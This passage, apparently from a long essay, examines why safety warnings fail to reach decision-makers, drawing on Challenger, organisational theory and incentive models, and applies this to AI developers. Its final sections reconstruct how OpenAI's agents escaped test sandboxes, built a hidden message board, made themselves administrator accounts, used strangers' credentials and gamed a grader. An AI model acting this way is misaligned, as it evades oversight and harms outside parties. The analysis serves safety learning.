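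Each safe landing supported the analysis less than it seemed to. If every flight with a damaged ring had a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, there would still be about a 60% chance of ten such flights in a row landing safely. The warning signs were also hard to interpret at the time. Vaughan describes some as mixed, because flights without damage followed the damaged ones, others as weak, because their meaning was unclear when they appeared, and later ones as routine, because they were so frequent.

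Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, explains how senior managers could know little about why the problem with the rings was judged acceptable, even if nobody hid the problem. NASA reviewed each flight at four levels. Engineers argued over details at the lowest level, and each higher level had less time and less detail. Specialists struggled to follow one another's work, and the volume of paperwork made it easy to miss what mattered.

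The day before the launch, 34 people at three sites joined a telephone conference. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center replied that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so the data did not show that cold was the cause. The engineers had focused on flights with damage, and among those flights temperature made no obvious difference. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. NASA and Thiokol already had the data for this comparison, but nobody on the call presented it.

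Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone had further comments, nobody spoke. People at the other sites could not tell that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The senior officials who gave the final approval did not learn of the argument, because the Marshall managers did not think that a question they had settled with Thiokol needed to go higher.

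Structural secrecy may not be the whole explanation. During the private discussion, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", which sounds a lot like commercial pressure. Vaughan accepted that there was pressure to keep to the schedule, but thought people at NASA had come to regard it as normal. In an earlier analysis, which *Barry Turner* quotes, she wrote that the competitive environment, the regulators and NASA's structure all affected how people shared and interpreted information. The case supports the organisational view but doesn't rule out the incentive view.

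At an AI company, normalisation might begin with an agent that strays slightly outside its test environment and does no harm. Staff investigate, find a plausible reason and carry on. The next time an agent strays, they compare the incident with the first one rather than with their original expectation that agents would stay inside.

### How leaders treat bad news

NASA's reviews were elaborate, so more procedure would not obviously have saved Challenger. The sociologist Ron Westrum puts more weight on leaders' priorities, because staff learn from them what to report. He distinguishes three types of culture. In a pathological one, leaders care mostly about their own power, and people hoard information or use it against rivals. In a bureaucratic one, they care about rules and departmental territory, so information travels through the standard channels even in an emergency. In a generative one,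 they care about the mission, and people try to get information to whoever needs it by any route that works.

Software companies may know the scheme from DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from a research programme on software teams. It distinguishes the three types of organisation partly by how they treat people who bring bad news. Pathological organisations punish them, bureaucratic ones neglect them, and generative ones train people to bring it. The guide also gives Westrum's criteria for good information, which must answer the receiver's questions, arrive in time and come in a form the receiver can use. An alert sent to an engineer who doesn't know what the test was supposed to do would fail the last criterion.

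The bureaucratic type is probably the most relevant to a well-meaning developer. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) describes cases where one unit decides that a hazardous operation should stop and another unit never gets the message. Westrum also noticed that people who cannot act on a danger tend to stop thinking about it. During the shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, managers who believed they could not repair damage to the shuttle made little effort to get photographs of it. Similarly, an engineer with no authority to halt a test might see little point in finding out whether it is safe to continue.

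Organisations also differ in how far they follow up a problem. Some suppress it, contain it within one unit, or explain it away to the public. Others fix the immediate case, fix every similar case, or look for the underlying cause. In 1999 a Massachusetts hospital found that its pathologists had misread 20 of 279 prostate biopsies. It then hired consultants to check about 6,000 more, informed the state and wrote to 88,000 patients. The hospital reported no measurable loss of business.

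Most of the evidence for the typology comes from cases like this. In a study of eight hospital units, those where supervisors encouraged openness reported up to ten times as many errors as the others, probably because staff were more willing to report them. This supports the claim about information but is weaker evidence about safety. One early study found lower death rates in intensive care units where staff cooperated well, but a follow-up did not confirm this.

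Culture is also a convenient explanation because it can be stretched to fit nearly any failure. Reason (1997) defines it as shared values and beliefs that interact with an organisation's structures and controls to produce norms of behaviour. The sociologist Susan Silbey complains that people who talk about "safety culture" often use the word "culture" with little of the theory behind it. A company can announce a better culture without changing its summaries, who writes them, or who has the authority to stop anything.

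### How much silence is worth

ESREDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidance from a European safety association, concludes that an organisation doesn't learn from an incident unless it completes every step, from reporting to checking that the fix worked. Even if each step is fairly reliable, many real warnings can be lost along the way. If we calculate these losses and include false alarms, we can also work out how much an executive can conclude from hearing nothing.

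Suppose a concern has to pass through four levels of management before it reaches the chief executive. Managers can partly tell real dangers from false alarms, so each independently passes on a true warning with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3. Somebody at the bottom always raises a concern, whether or not the danger is real, and the chief executive initially thinks there is a 5% chance of danger.

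A true warning then reaches the top 41% of the time (0.8^4), and a false one 0.8% of the time (0.3^4). Adding a second, separate channel raises the figure for true warnings to 65%, because a warning is now lost only if both channels fail (1 − 0.59²). The table compares adding a channel with removing two levels of management.

| Arrangement | True warning arrives | False warning arrives | Chance of danger if the chief executive hears nothing | Chance of danger after a warning arrives |
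|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, four levels | 41% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 73% |
| Two channels, four levels each | 65% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 68% |
| One channel, two levels | 64% | 9% | 2.0% | 27% |

With one long channel, a chief executive who hears nothing should lower the estimated probability of a real danger from 5% to only about 3%, because most true warnings would have been lost on the way up. If people at the bottom noticed only half of the real dangers, the estimate should fall only to about 4%.

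Both the second channel and the shorter chain get about two-thirds of true warnings to the top. But the shorter chain lets through more than five times as many false ones. Nearly three-quarters of the warnings that arrive through it are false, so the chief executive may start ignoring them. On these assumptions, adding a channel is better than removing managers, because managers filter out false warnings.

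The gain from a second channel depends on the two channels failing independently. If both end with the same manager, the chance that a true warning arrives falls only from 65% to 61%. Shared beliefs would reduce the gain more. If everyone in the company thinks that odd network traffic is a configuration problem, a second channel adds very little.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz similarly compared hierarchies with polyarchies in a 1986 paper. In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Hierarchies therefore reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones. Which does better depends on the mix of projects and how well the evaluators judge them.

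Requiring every reviewer at an AI company to approve a launch makes a dangerous model less likely to get through, but requiring every manager to pass on a warning makes the warning less likely to get through too. A cautious company would want a hierarchy for releasing models and something closer to a polyarchy for stopping them, so that one worried person can at least pause the work.

### The argument inside AI companies

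In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and made a version of this argument in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, which OpenAI defends as a way to learn from real use. He argued that trial and error guarantees periodic failures, and that dangerous technology needs the kind of care taken in nuclear power and aviation. He wrote that he had never met an OpenAI colleague from either field. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his praise for "layers of redundancy", which keep an inevitable human error from becoming a disaster. Mint reported that he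 wanted more use of safety expertise from other industries, and new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was trying to catch bad behaviour earlier in training by working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

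The August pause on Astra supports OpenAI's reply. But a company can only pause for a danger its decision-makers know about, so the reply doesn't settle whether warnings reach them. Robinson's essay doesn't settle it either. He was well placed to see how the company turned test results into public documents, and his complaint about the lack of outside expertise resembles Turner's point about shared assumptions. The incidents he cited included the Hugging Face hack and a later failure of a shutdown mechanism, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. They are mainly evidence that safeguards failed, and don't by themselves show that someone raised a warning that never reached decision-makers.

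Robinson also blamed "unimpeded optimism", whereas structural secrecy and uncertainty absorption could happen even if a company's staff were pessimistic. The remedies therefore differ, because hiring humbler people would not change what a summary leaves out. Tom's Hardware reported that Robinson thought it was nearly impossible to change the company from inside because everything moved so fast.

Interviews with people who build AI agents show the first steps in more detail. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM for about an hour each. The developers discussed the principles that worried them most for their own product, ranked five relevant risks, and mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce.

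They were best at seeing risks close to the product's intended use. Nineteen talked about inaccurate models, whose errors can build up over a long task, and 16 talked about actions that nobody could explain or trace. They paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses or threats to users' privacy. They mostly ranked risks by the consequences for the product, such as poor performance, failures in use, lost users or breaches of regulation, which leaves no obvious place for harm to people who never use it.

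The division of work was also an obstacle. Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw that was "not a priority" for the team that had built it, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround. Another had combined parts from several teams and found it hard to establish who was responsible when the agent failed. Nine felt that agents were too new for the company to offer established guidance. One reported having no resources at all, although IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance tools. The study did not assess how well these resources covered agents, but structural secrecy would leave developers unaware of resources that exist.

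Specialisation also has benefits. One developer's agent tried to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine. The company's security staff flagged the attempt, which the product team might have missed.

IBM is not a frontier developer, so the study is only indirect evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose evaluation teams look for large-scale harms full time. The interviews were also about the developers' own products, which probably encouraged them to talk about product risks. The numbers include only people who brought up a theme themselves, and others might have agreed if asked. Still, the researchers recruited people who had already worked on reducing the risks of agents, so they were probably more aware of those risks than the average developer.

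### What inquiries leave out

Research on lost warnings is biased by hindsight, because almost all of it starts with a disaster. People who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments in the 1970s. Turner knew this and asked readers not to judge decision-makers too harshly using knowledge those people did not have. In 1986, Challenger's O-rings were one entry among hundreds on NASA's list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, though they look like an obvious danger now.

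In the invented company with four levels of management, 50 out of 1,000 concerns are real. About 20 of those reach the chief executive, along with eight false alarms, and the other 30 do not. If one of the 30 leads to a disaster, the inquiry will find a clear warning and a manager who failed to pass it on. It will probably not look at the 942 false alarms that managers were right to stop, many of which may have looked just like the real warning.

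The case studies also lack a comparison group. Taylor, Carhart and colleagues, in *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, found strong similarities in the organisational and cultural background of twelve disasters from different industries. But poor communication and unclear responsibilities may be nearly as common in organisations that never have a disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in *Barry Turner*, objected that accident investigations leave out similar systems that did not fail.

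Perrow also argued that some accidents would happen even in an organisation with perfect communication. In complicated systems, several small faults can combine in a way that nobody foresaw, and if the parts depend closely on one another, there is no time to step in. Other accidents happen because the best available engineering knowledge was wrong. Neither kind of accident necessarily produces a warning, so better reporting lines would not help.

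Given these objections, an old email found after an accident is not enough to show that an organisation handled warnings badly. Better evidence would include how many similar emails there were, what the recipients knew then, and whether anyone could easily have checked the warning. The Challenger case meets this standard fairly well. The engineers made a specific recommendation before the launch, and the temperature comparison used data that NASA and Thiokol already had.

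### Hierarchies that hear bad news

From the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that did dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant. The organisations were highly specialised, and the carriers had very strict hierarchies, so neither specialisation nor hierarchy makes the loss of warnings inevitable.

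During busy operations on an aircraft carrier, a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the flight deck can stop a landing without asking an officer. The normal chain of command returns afterwards. This resembles Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, but only for decisions to stop. Several people watch the same operation and talk constantly, so there is a good chance that someone will notice another person's mistake. In one well-known episode, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The airborne planes went to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation for reporting the loss.

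Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised the research as five habits. People in these organisations treat small failures as signs of larger ones, resist simple explanations, track what is happening at the front line, practise recovering from surprises, and let whoever knows most make the decision. Resisting simple explanations directly counters uncertainty absorption.

This research has its own selection problem, since the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied US nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental detonation or launch, and found a series of close calls. Some of the people involved had learned little from them or had played them down. La Porte himself seems to have been guarded, since he described high-reliability organisations as "unlikely, demanding and at risk" in the title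 of a 1996 paper.

A fast-growing AI company could easily copy some of these practices, such as letting any engineer pause a test, publicly thanking people who raise false alarms, and having researchers brief security staff before an unusual run. Growth alone need not prevent this, since aircraft carriers replace much of their crew every year and cope through constant training. But new sailors learn jobs that the navy has refined over decades, while many jobs at an AI company are so new that nobody has experience in them.

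The extra staff and time required are a greater obstacle. An AI company would need more people to have a second team watch every risky test, and its work would take longer if it stopped whenever either team was unsure. Air traffic controllers can space planes further apart in bad weather, and the airlines accept the delays. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control also don't have to release a better product than a rival every few months.

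Knowledge of what normal operation looks like is the hardest thing to copy. The organisations in the Berkeley studies understood their equipment well and tried not to learn about their worst failures by trial and error. But training a frontier model is largely an experiment to find out what it can do. A sailor knows that a loose tool doesn't belong on a flight deck, but an engineer who sees an agent contact an unfamiliar network address may be unable to tell whether the test called for it.

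## The incentive case: pay, targets and launch dates bias what is reported

An engineer who can't tell whether an agent was supposed to contact a strange address still has to decide whether to report it. A report may take an afternoon and delay colleagues' work, and if the cause turns out to be a configuration error, everyone will know who raised the alarm. Nobody will know there was a decision to make if the engineer says nothing and no harm follows. Even a correct warning may get little thanks, because if the company acts in time, the harm never occurs and the delay looks needless.

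On the incentive view, warnings get lost because passing them on is bad for the person who holds them, and acting on them is bad for the executive who decides. This can happen without anyone lying. A tester who thinks the chance of danger is somewhere between 0.1% and 5% can honestly report a low figure or a high one, and the low one causes less trouble.

A hostile response can make it even harder to raise a warning. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report from September 2026, reports that the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Hacktron finds flaws for a living,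 so it could dismiss the remark more easily than a junior employee could.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests left out.

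The same model fits an AI developer. Suppose an employee spends t₁ hours on work the company can measure, such as raising a benchmark score, increasing usage or shipping on time, and t₂ hours looking for dangers that nobody has listed. The employee gets a salary plus a bonus of *a* for each hour's worth of measured work. Both kinds of work are equally tiring, so the personal cost C depends only on the total hours. An employee who thinks only about pay and effort keeps working until the bonus for another hour just equals its cost:

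a = C′(t₁ + t₂)

Here C′ is the cost of one more hour. An hour spent looking for unknown dangers costs the same but earns no bonus, so t₂ falls to zero whenever the bonus is positive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so the employee still works without a bonus and, up to that point, is willing to divide the hours however the employer asks. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in the model therefore pays a fixed wage, even when the employer could measure the other task well.

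This can happen inside a safety team too. Tests for listed capabilities produce scores and completion dates, which look good in a performance review. A week spent reading an agent's logs without finding anything is hard to distinguish from a wasted week. That may be one reason safety frameworks contain so few commitments to look for unknown risks, although such commitments are also harder to write. Product targets can have a similar effect, as when OpenAI released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025 after users had responded well to it.

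The model's extreme result needs qualifying. Many people join safety teams because they want to find dangers, and they will keep looking if the work matters more to them than the lost bonus. One task can also make another easier. A tester who runs more scored tests gets to know the AI model and may notice odd behaviour sooner. If so, rewarding the scores does less damage. Developers publish little about how they review employees' performance, so it is hard to say how strong the effect is in practice.

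Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, giving one person the tasks that are easiest to measure and another the rest. Frontier developers do something like this when they set up separate evaluation teams. But this can make the organisational problem worse, because product engineers who see a model behave strangely every day have little reason to investigate, and the evaluation team may never see the behaviour.

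### When it pays to stop

An executive who compares only expected losses should halt work when

p × L > H

where p is the probability of harm, L is the loss if it happens and H is the cost of halting. (The earlier rule for acting on a warning counted the cost of a delay only when the alarm was false. This one counts it either way, which makes little difference when p is small.)

As an invented example, suppose a halt costs $2 million and the harm would cost $1 billion. Halting is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 0.2%. If the company bears only a tenth of the loss, or $100 million, and counts only its own losses, the threshold rises to 2%.

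| Probability of harm | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the company | Result if a halt costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $0.1 million | Carrying on is cheaper for both |
| 1% | $10 million | $1 million | A halt is cheaper overall, but not for the company |
| 5% | $50 million | $5 million | A halt is cheaper for both |

Few people can reliably tell a 0.2% chance from a 2% chance of something that has never happened, so it is easy to settle on a convenient estimate.

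This gap depends on who suffers the harm. If a faulty model destroys the developer's own data, the developer bears the whole loss and the two thresholds are the same. Customers can negotiate better terms beforehand, cancel or demand a refund, which shifts part of their loss to the company. Hugging Face could not protect itself by declining to buy the model.

Courts can make a developer pay outsiders, but only up to what it owns or has insured. In the filing for its first sale of shares to the public (IPO), Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company worth $100 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most 1% of it, so its share of the loss shrinks as the disaster grows. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its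 S-1* that investors in Anthropic's shares and investors in its bonds would fare the same if AI killed everyone.

Competition can raise the cost of a halt. If rivals would use a two-week pause to take customers, the halt might cost $20 million instead of $2 million. The threshold would then be 2% even for a company that bore the entire loss, and 20% for one that bore a tenth of it.

### What staff shares do

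Employees at frontier developers often own shares that have become very valuable. When Anthropic bought back shares from staff in 2025, it capped sales at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) reported that employees' holdings averaged about $44 million at the November 2026 IPO price. Early employees hold much more than recent ones, so the average overstates what most employees have. Still, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* cites an estimate that about 96% of the staff held more than $1 million.

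OpenAI was still private, but its employees had also been able to sell shares. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* describes a buyback of roughly $7 billion in 2026, after sales of $6.6 billion the previous October and $1.5 billion in 2024.

Owning shares can give an employee a financial reason to speak up as well as a reason to stay silent. Suppose an employee with $44 million in shares expects a warning to delay a launch and lower the share price by 0.5%. The warning would cost that employee $220,000 on paper. But if the danger is real and the resulting scandal would cut the price by 30%, silence could cost $13.2 million. With these invented percentages, the employee does better financially by speaking up if the chance of danger is above about 1.7%.

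Shares therefore give staff a reason to prevent disasters that would hurt the company. They also give everyone who might object roughly the same financial interest as the company, which doesn't include preventing harm that never affects the share price. A tester on a fixed salary would be closer to neutral.

The rules on selling shares also matter. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must schedule sales at least 30 days ahead. This requirement is meant to prevent insider trading and let executives discuss sensitive matters more openly with staff, which could help warnings circulate. But an employee who learns of a serious danger can't quickly sell before the news gets out, so they have a financial reason to hope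 it stays secret.

Leaving is also expensive for employees. Andrew Benson told CNN, according to IBTimes UK, that Anthropic had seen very little attrition and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. At OpenAI, departing employees once faced exit agreements under which they could lose their equity if they criticised the company.

Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried about keeping employees committed to the mission with so much money involved. Its interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, though candidates can guess which answer the company wants. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Anthropic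 matches shares that employees pledge to charity. Mowshowitz notes that employees also get special votes on some matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged. This gives more say to people with less personal money at stake, although their chosen charities still benefit from a high share price.

This evidence establishes a motive but gives little indication of its effect. Five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Wealth evidently hasn't stopped everyone from voicing concerns, but these employees spoke anonymously to a reporter, which is different from putting a warning in a launch report.

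### Launch dates set before the tests end

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of the company's preparedness process. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a party before testing began. Testers then squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

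A representative of the team said that a week had been enough, but that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners and promised more time in future. Its "fallback plan" was to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. This was a good idea because it made it much easier to hold back the new version. Employees also expected the model to pass, so the short schedule may have reflected an honest belief that the risk was low.

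Testing also extended beyond that one week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June. They started about two months before launch and continued for more than a month after it. OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, so part of the later testing may have covered features the public couldn't yet use.

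Similar complaints appeared in April 2025, when the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). They had six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. According to the same report, OpenAI had run some of its more demanding tests, in which staff train a model further to find out how dangerous it could become, only on older and less capable models, and had also tested "checkpoints", unfinished versions of models that it went on developing.

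OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can partly make up for a short testing period. Suppose testers need ten days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any given day. They would find it about half the time in one week of testing, and about 98% of the time in six weeks. If automation tripled their pace, they would find it in a single week about 88% of the time. But automation mainly speeds up existing tests. It helps less with an unfamiliar danger, because people need time to notice something odd and think about it.

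The 2026 case is more direct. According to DT Next, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed. A spokesperson said OpenAI takes any such report seriously, has internal channels for safety concerns, and was strengthening security in research and testing.

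David Robinson made a similar complaint after resigning from OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes him describing a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". Comparable accounts from Google DeepMind and Meta are scarcer, possibly only because fewer of their employees have talked to reporters.

### Who has to prove what

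A launch date also influences who bears the burden of proof. An unclear test result leads to release if the model will launch on schedule unless someone shows that it is dangerous, but to delay if someone must first show that it is safe. Shorter tests produce more unclear results, so when launch is the default, they make release more likely even if every tester reports honestly.

The burden of proof can shift without anyone announcing it. After the Challenger accident, Thiokol's head of engineering testified that his team usually had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but on the night before the launch they found themselves trying to prove that it wasn't.

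Robinson's complaint about iterative deployment is partly about this. OpenAI does sometimes wait for evidence of safety, as it did when it paused work on Astra in August. Anthropic's position is less definite. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company said in its IPO documents that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Somebody has to make these judgements, but the people who make them at a developer usually have a stake in the launch.

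### Reasons to be careful

The incentive view would predict reckless releases every time if nothing pushed in the other direction, and several things do. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the industry's reputation and provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation, as KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reported. This is a real reason for caution. It also means that rivals would share the cost of one company's mistake, so each company still has too little reason to avoid one. Rules that bind everybody would help with that, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. (Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so they are a poor guide to how its executives decide.)

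Business customers also help. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has argued that companies want models they can easily control and understand. A bank that buys an agent doesn't want it to delete the bank's records. The bank has less reason to ask how the developer's testing affected outsiders, though a model that breaks out of tests may well misbehave for customers too.

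Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance shareholders' interests against a mission of responsible AI development. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less for this reason. If they do, they presumably expect the mission to lower their returns.

Staff concerns have sometimes prevailed. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, because of security concerns that its researchers had raised. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Both decisions count against the claim that launch dates always take priority. However, OpenAI's decision came after months of bad publicity, when another incident would have been unusually damaging. The incentive view predicts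 caution at such a time, so a costly delay during a quiet period would be stronger evidence against it.

Managers are also right to stop many warnings, because most odd results are harmless. Some people gain from exaggerating danger. A safety team may get a larger budget, a company may benefit from the attention drawn by an alarmingly powerful product, and a former employee may want to justify leaving. Newspaper accounts are also biased, because employees who think testing went well seldom call a reporter. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed in its article.

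### Telling bias from honest disagreement

Two people can disagree about the risk shown by the same test results without money influencing either of them, so owning shares doesn't prove that someone's judgment is biased. Timing alone doesn't prove it either. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, from the newsletter itbb, points out that Anthropic loosened its safety policy in steps, each at a higher valuation, and dropped its commitment to pause in the same month that it raised $30 billion. But Anthropic's valuation was rising nearly all the time, so almost any policy change would have come at a higher valuation than the last.

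Comparing the judgments of people who see the same material would give better evidence. A developer could remove the launch date from a set of old test reports and give them to reviewers with no shares in the company. If the reviewers' risk estimates were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than those of the original decision-makers, the cause would probably be honest disagreement. If they were nearly always higher, incentives would be a likely explanation, though people who aren't responsible for a product may also be too cautious. Checking both sets of estimates against what later happened would help to distinguish the effect of incentives from the reviewers' excess caution.

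A developer could also check for bias by comparing testers' first notes with the version that executives read, and counting how many reassuring and worrying details were removed. Ordinary summarising should remove both kinds about equally often. Some softening would be reasonable, because testers should report anything odd and many oddities have innocent explanations. It would be more suspicious if equally strong evidence got milder wording as a launch approached, or if test scores clustered just below the thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

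The developers hold the records, so outsiders can't do most of this, but they can sometimes look at the reasons people gave at the time. As the New York Times describes it, OpenAI's executives answered the two employees' emails by talking about the release date. If the executives had instead explained why the existing monitoring was good enough, the exchange would look like a disagreement about risk.

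## Were the signs seen in time? OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

Apart from the two employees' emails, OpenAI had several more specific signs of trouble before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives the dates of these signs and describes, in varying detail, what staff did about them, so outsiders can partly reconstruct who knew what, and when.

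The signs came first from training runs and later from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs such tests, with some safeguards switched off, in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. Agents in these sandboxes installed software through Artifactory, a server OpenAI ran for that purpose, and discovered they could also leave notes for one another there. OpenAI calls the collection of notes a message board, although no employee had set one up.

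### Late May: a team sees agents reach the internet

On May 12, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and begun adding their own. OpenAI reconstructed these events after the breach and does not mention any employee noticing them at the time.

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was, whether the team treated the behaviour as a bug, a security problem or a curiosity, or whom it told. The leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board in early July, so if the team did pass the news on, it had little effect.

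On the same day, agents created a repository on Hugging Face's site using login tokens that other people had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July breach, and the damage was probably slight. But anyone who had followed up the internet access in May might have discovered this use of the tokens. OpenAI would then have learned, more than six weeks before the breach, that its agents would use strangers' credentials on another company's systems.

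There were also signs in the training records. When OpenAI searched them after the breach, it found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original, but it obtained the original and copied the answer. The automatic grading counted this as a success and gave the agent a positive reward, though a person might have reported it as a warning.

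### June 27: staff trace an alert and let the test continue

On June 27, a security tool flagged port sweeps in OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reasons for this advice, and it isn't clear who received it or who made the final decision. The most likely explanation is that the staff thought the activity was part of the test. Agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so a responder would expect some port sweeping. Linking an alert to a scheduled test is also usually a good reason to close the case. If so, finding the source of the alert made it seem less serious. But the test did not require agents to use a message board or move around OpenAI's network.

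The responders also seem to have missed a more serious problem, the administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves on Artifactory the previous evening. OpenAI first mentions staff finding an unauthorised account on July 5. The run continued, and within two days of the alert the agents had gained a lasting ability to run their own commands on the server.

The other team's observation from May could have changed the assessment. In an invented example, a responder thinks that 1% of port sweeps during hacking tests come from escaping agents, then learns that agents in the same research systems reached the internet a month earlier. If 80% of real escapes but only 5% of harmless sweeps follow an incident like this, the chance of an escape rises to about 14%. Interrupting the test is debatable at 1%, but 14% seems high enough to justify a day's delay.

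### July 4 to 7: an outage and a repaired server

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and scripts that could run commands. Together, these showed that someone had taken control of the server as an administrator. The responders opened a security incident, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 OpenAI had a rebuilt server running and had reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

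As a response to a flaw in a supplier's product, this was quick and competent. Closing the hole and cancelling the stolen credentials removes much of the threat from an ordinary intruder. But these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company was about to start many more of them. Some came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old message board was in use, and rebuilding the server did not change what that model had learned. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents used it to reach the internet again, and later that day they started a new message board.

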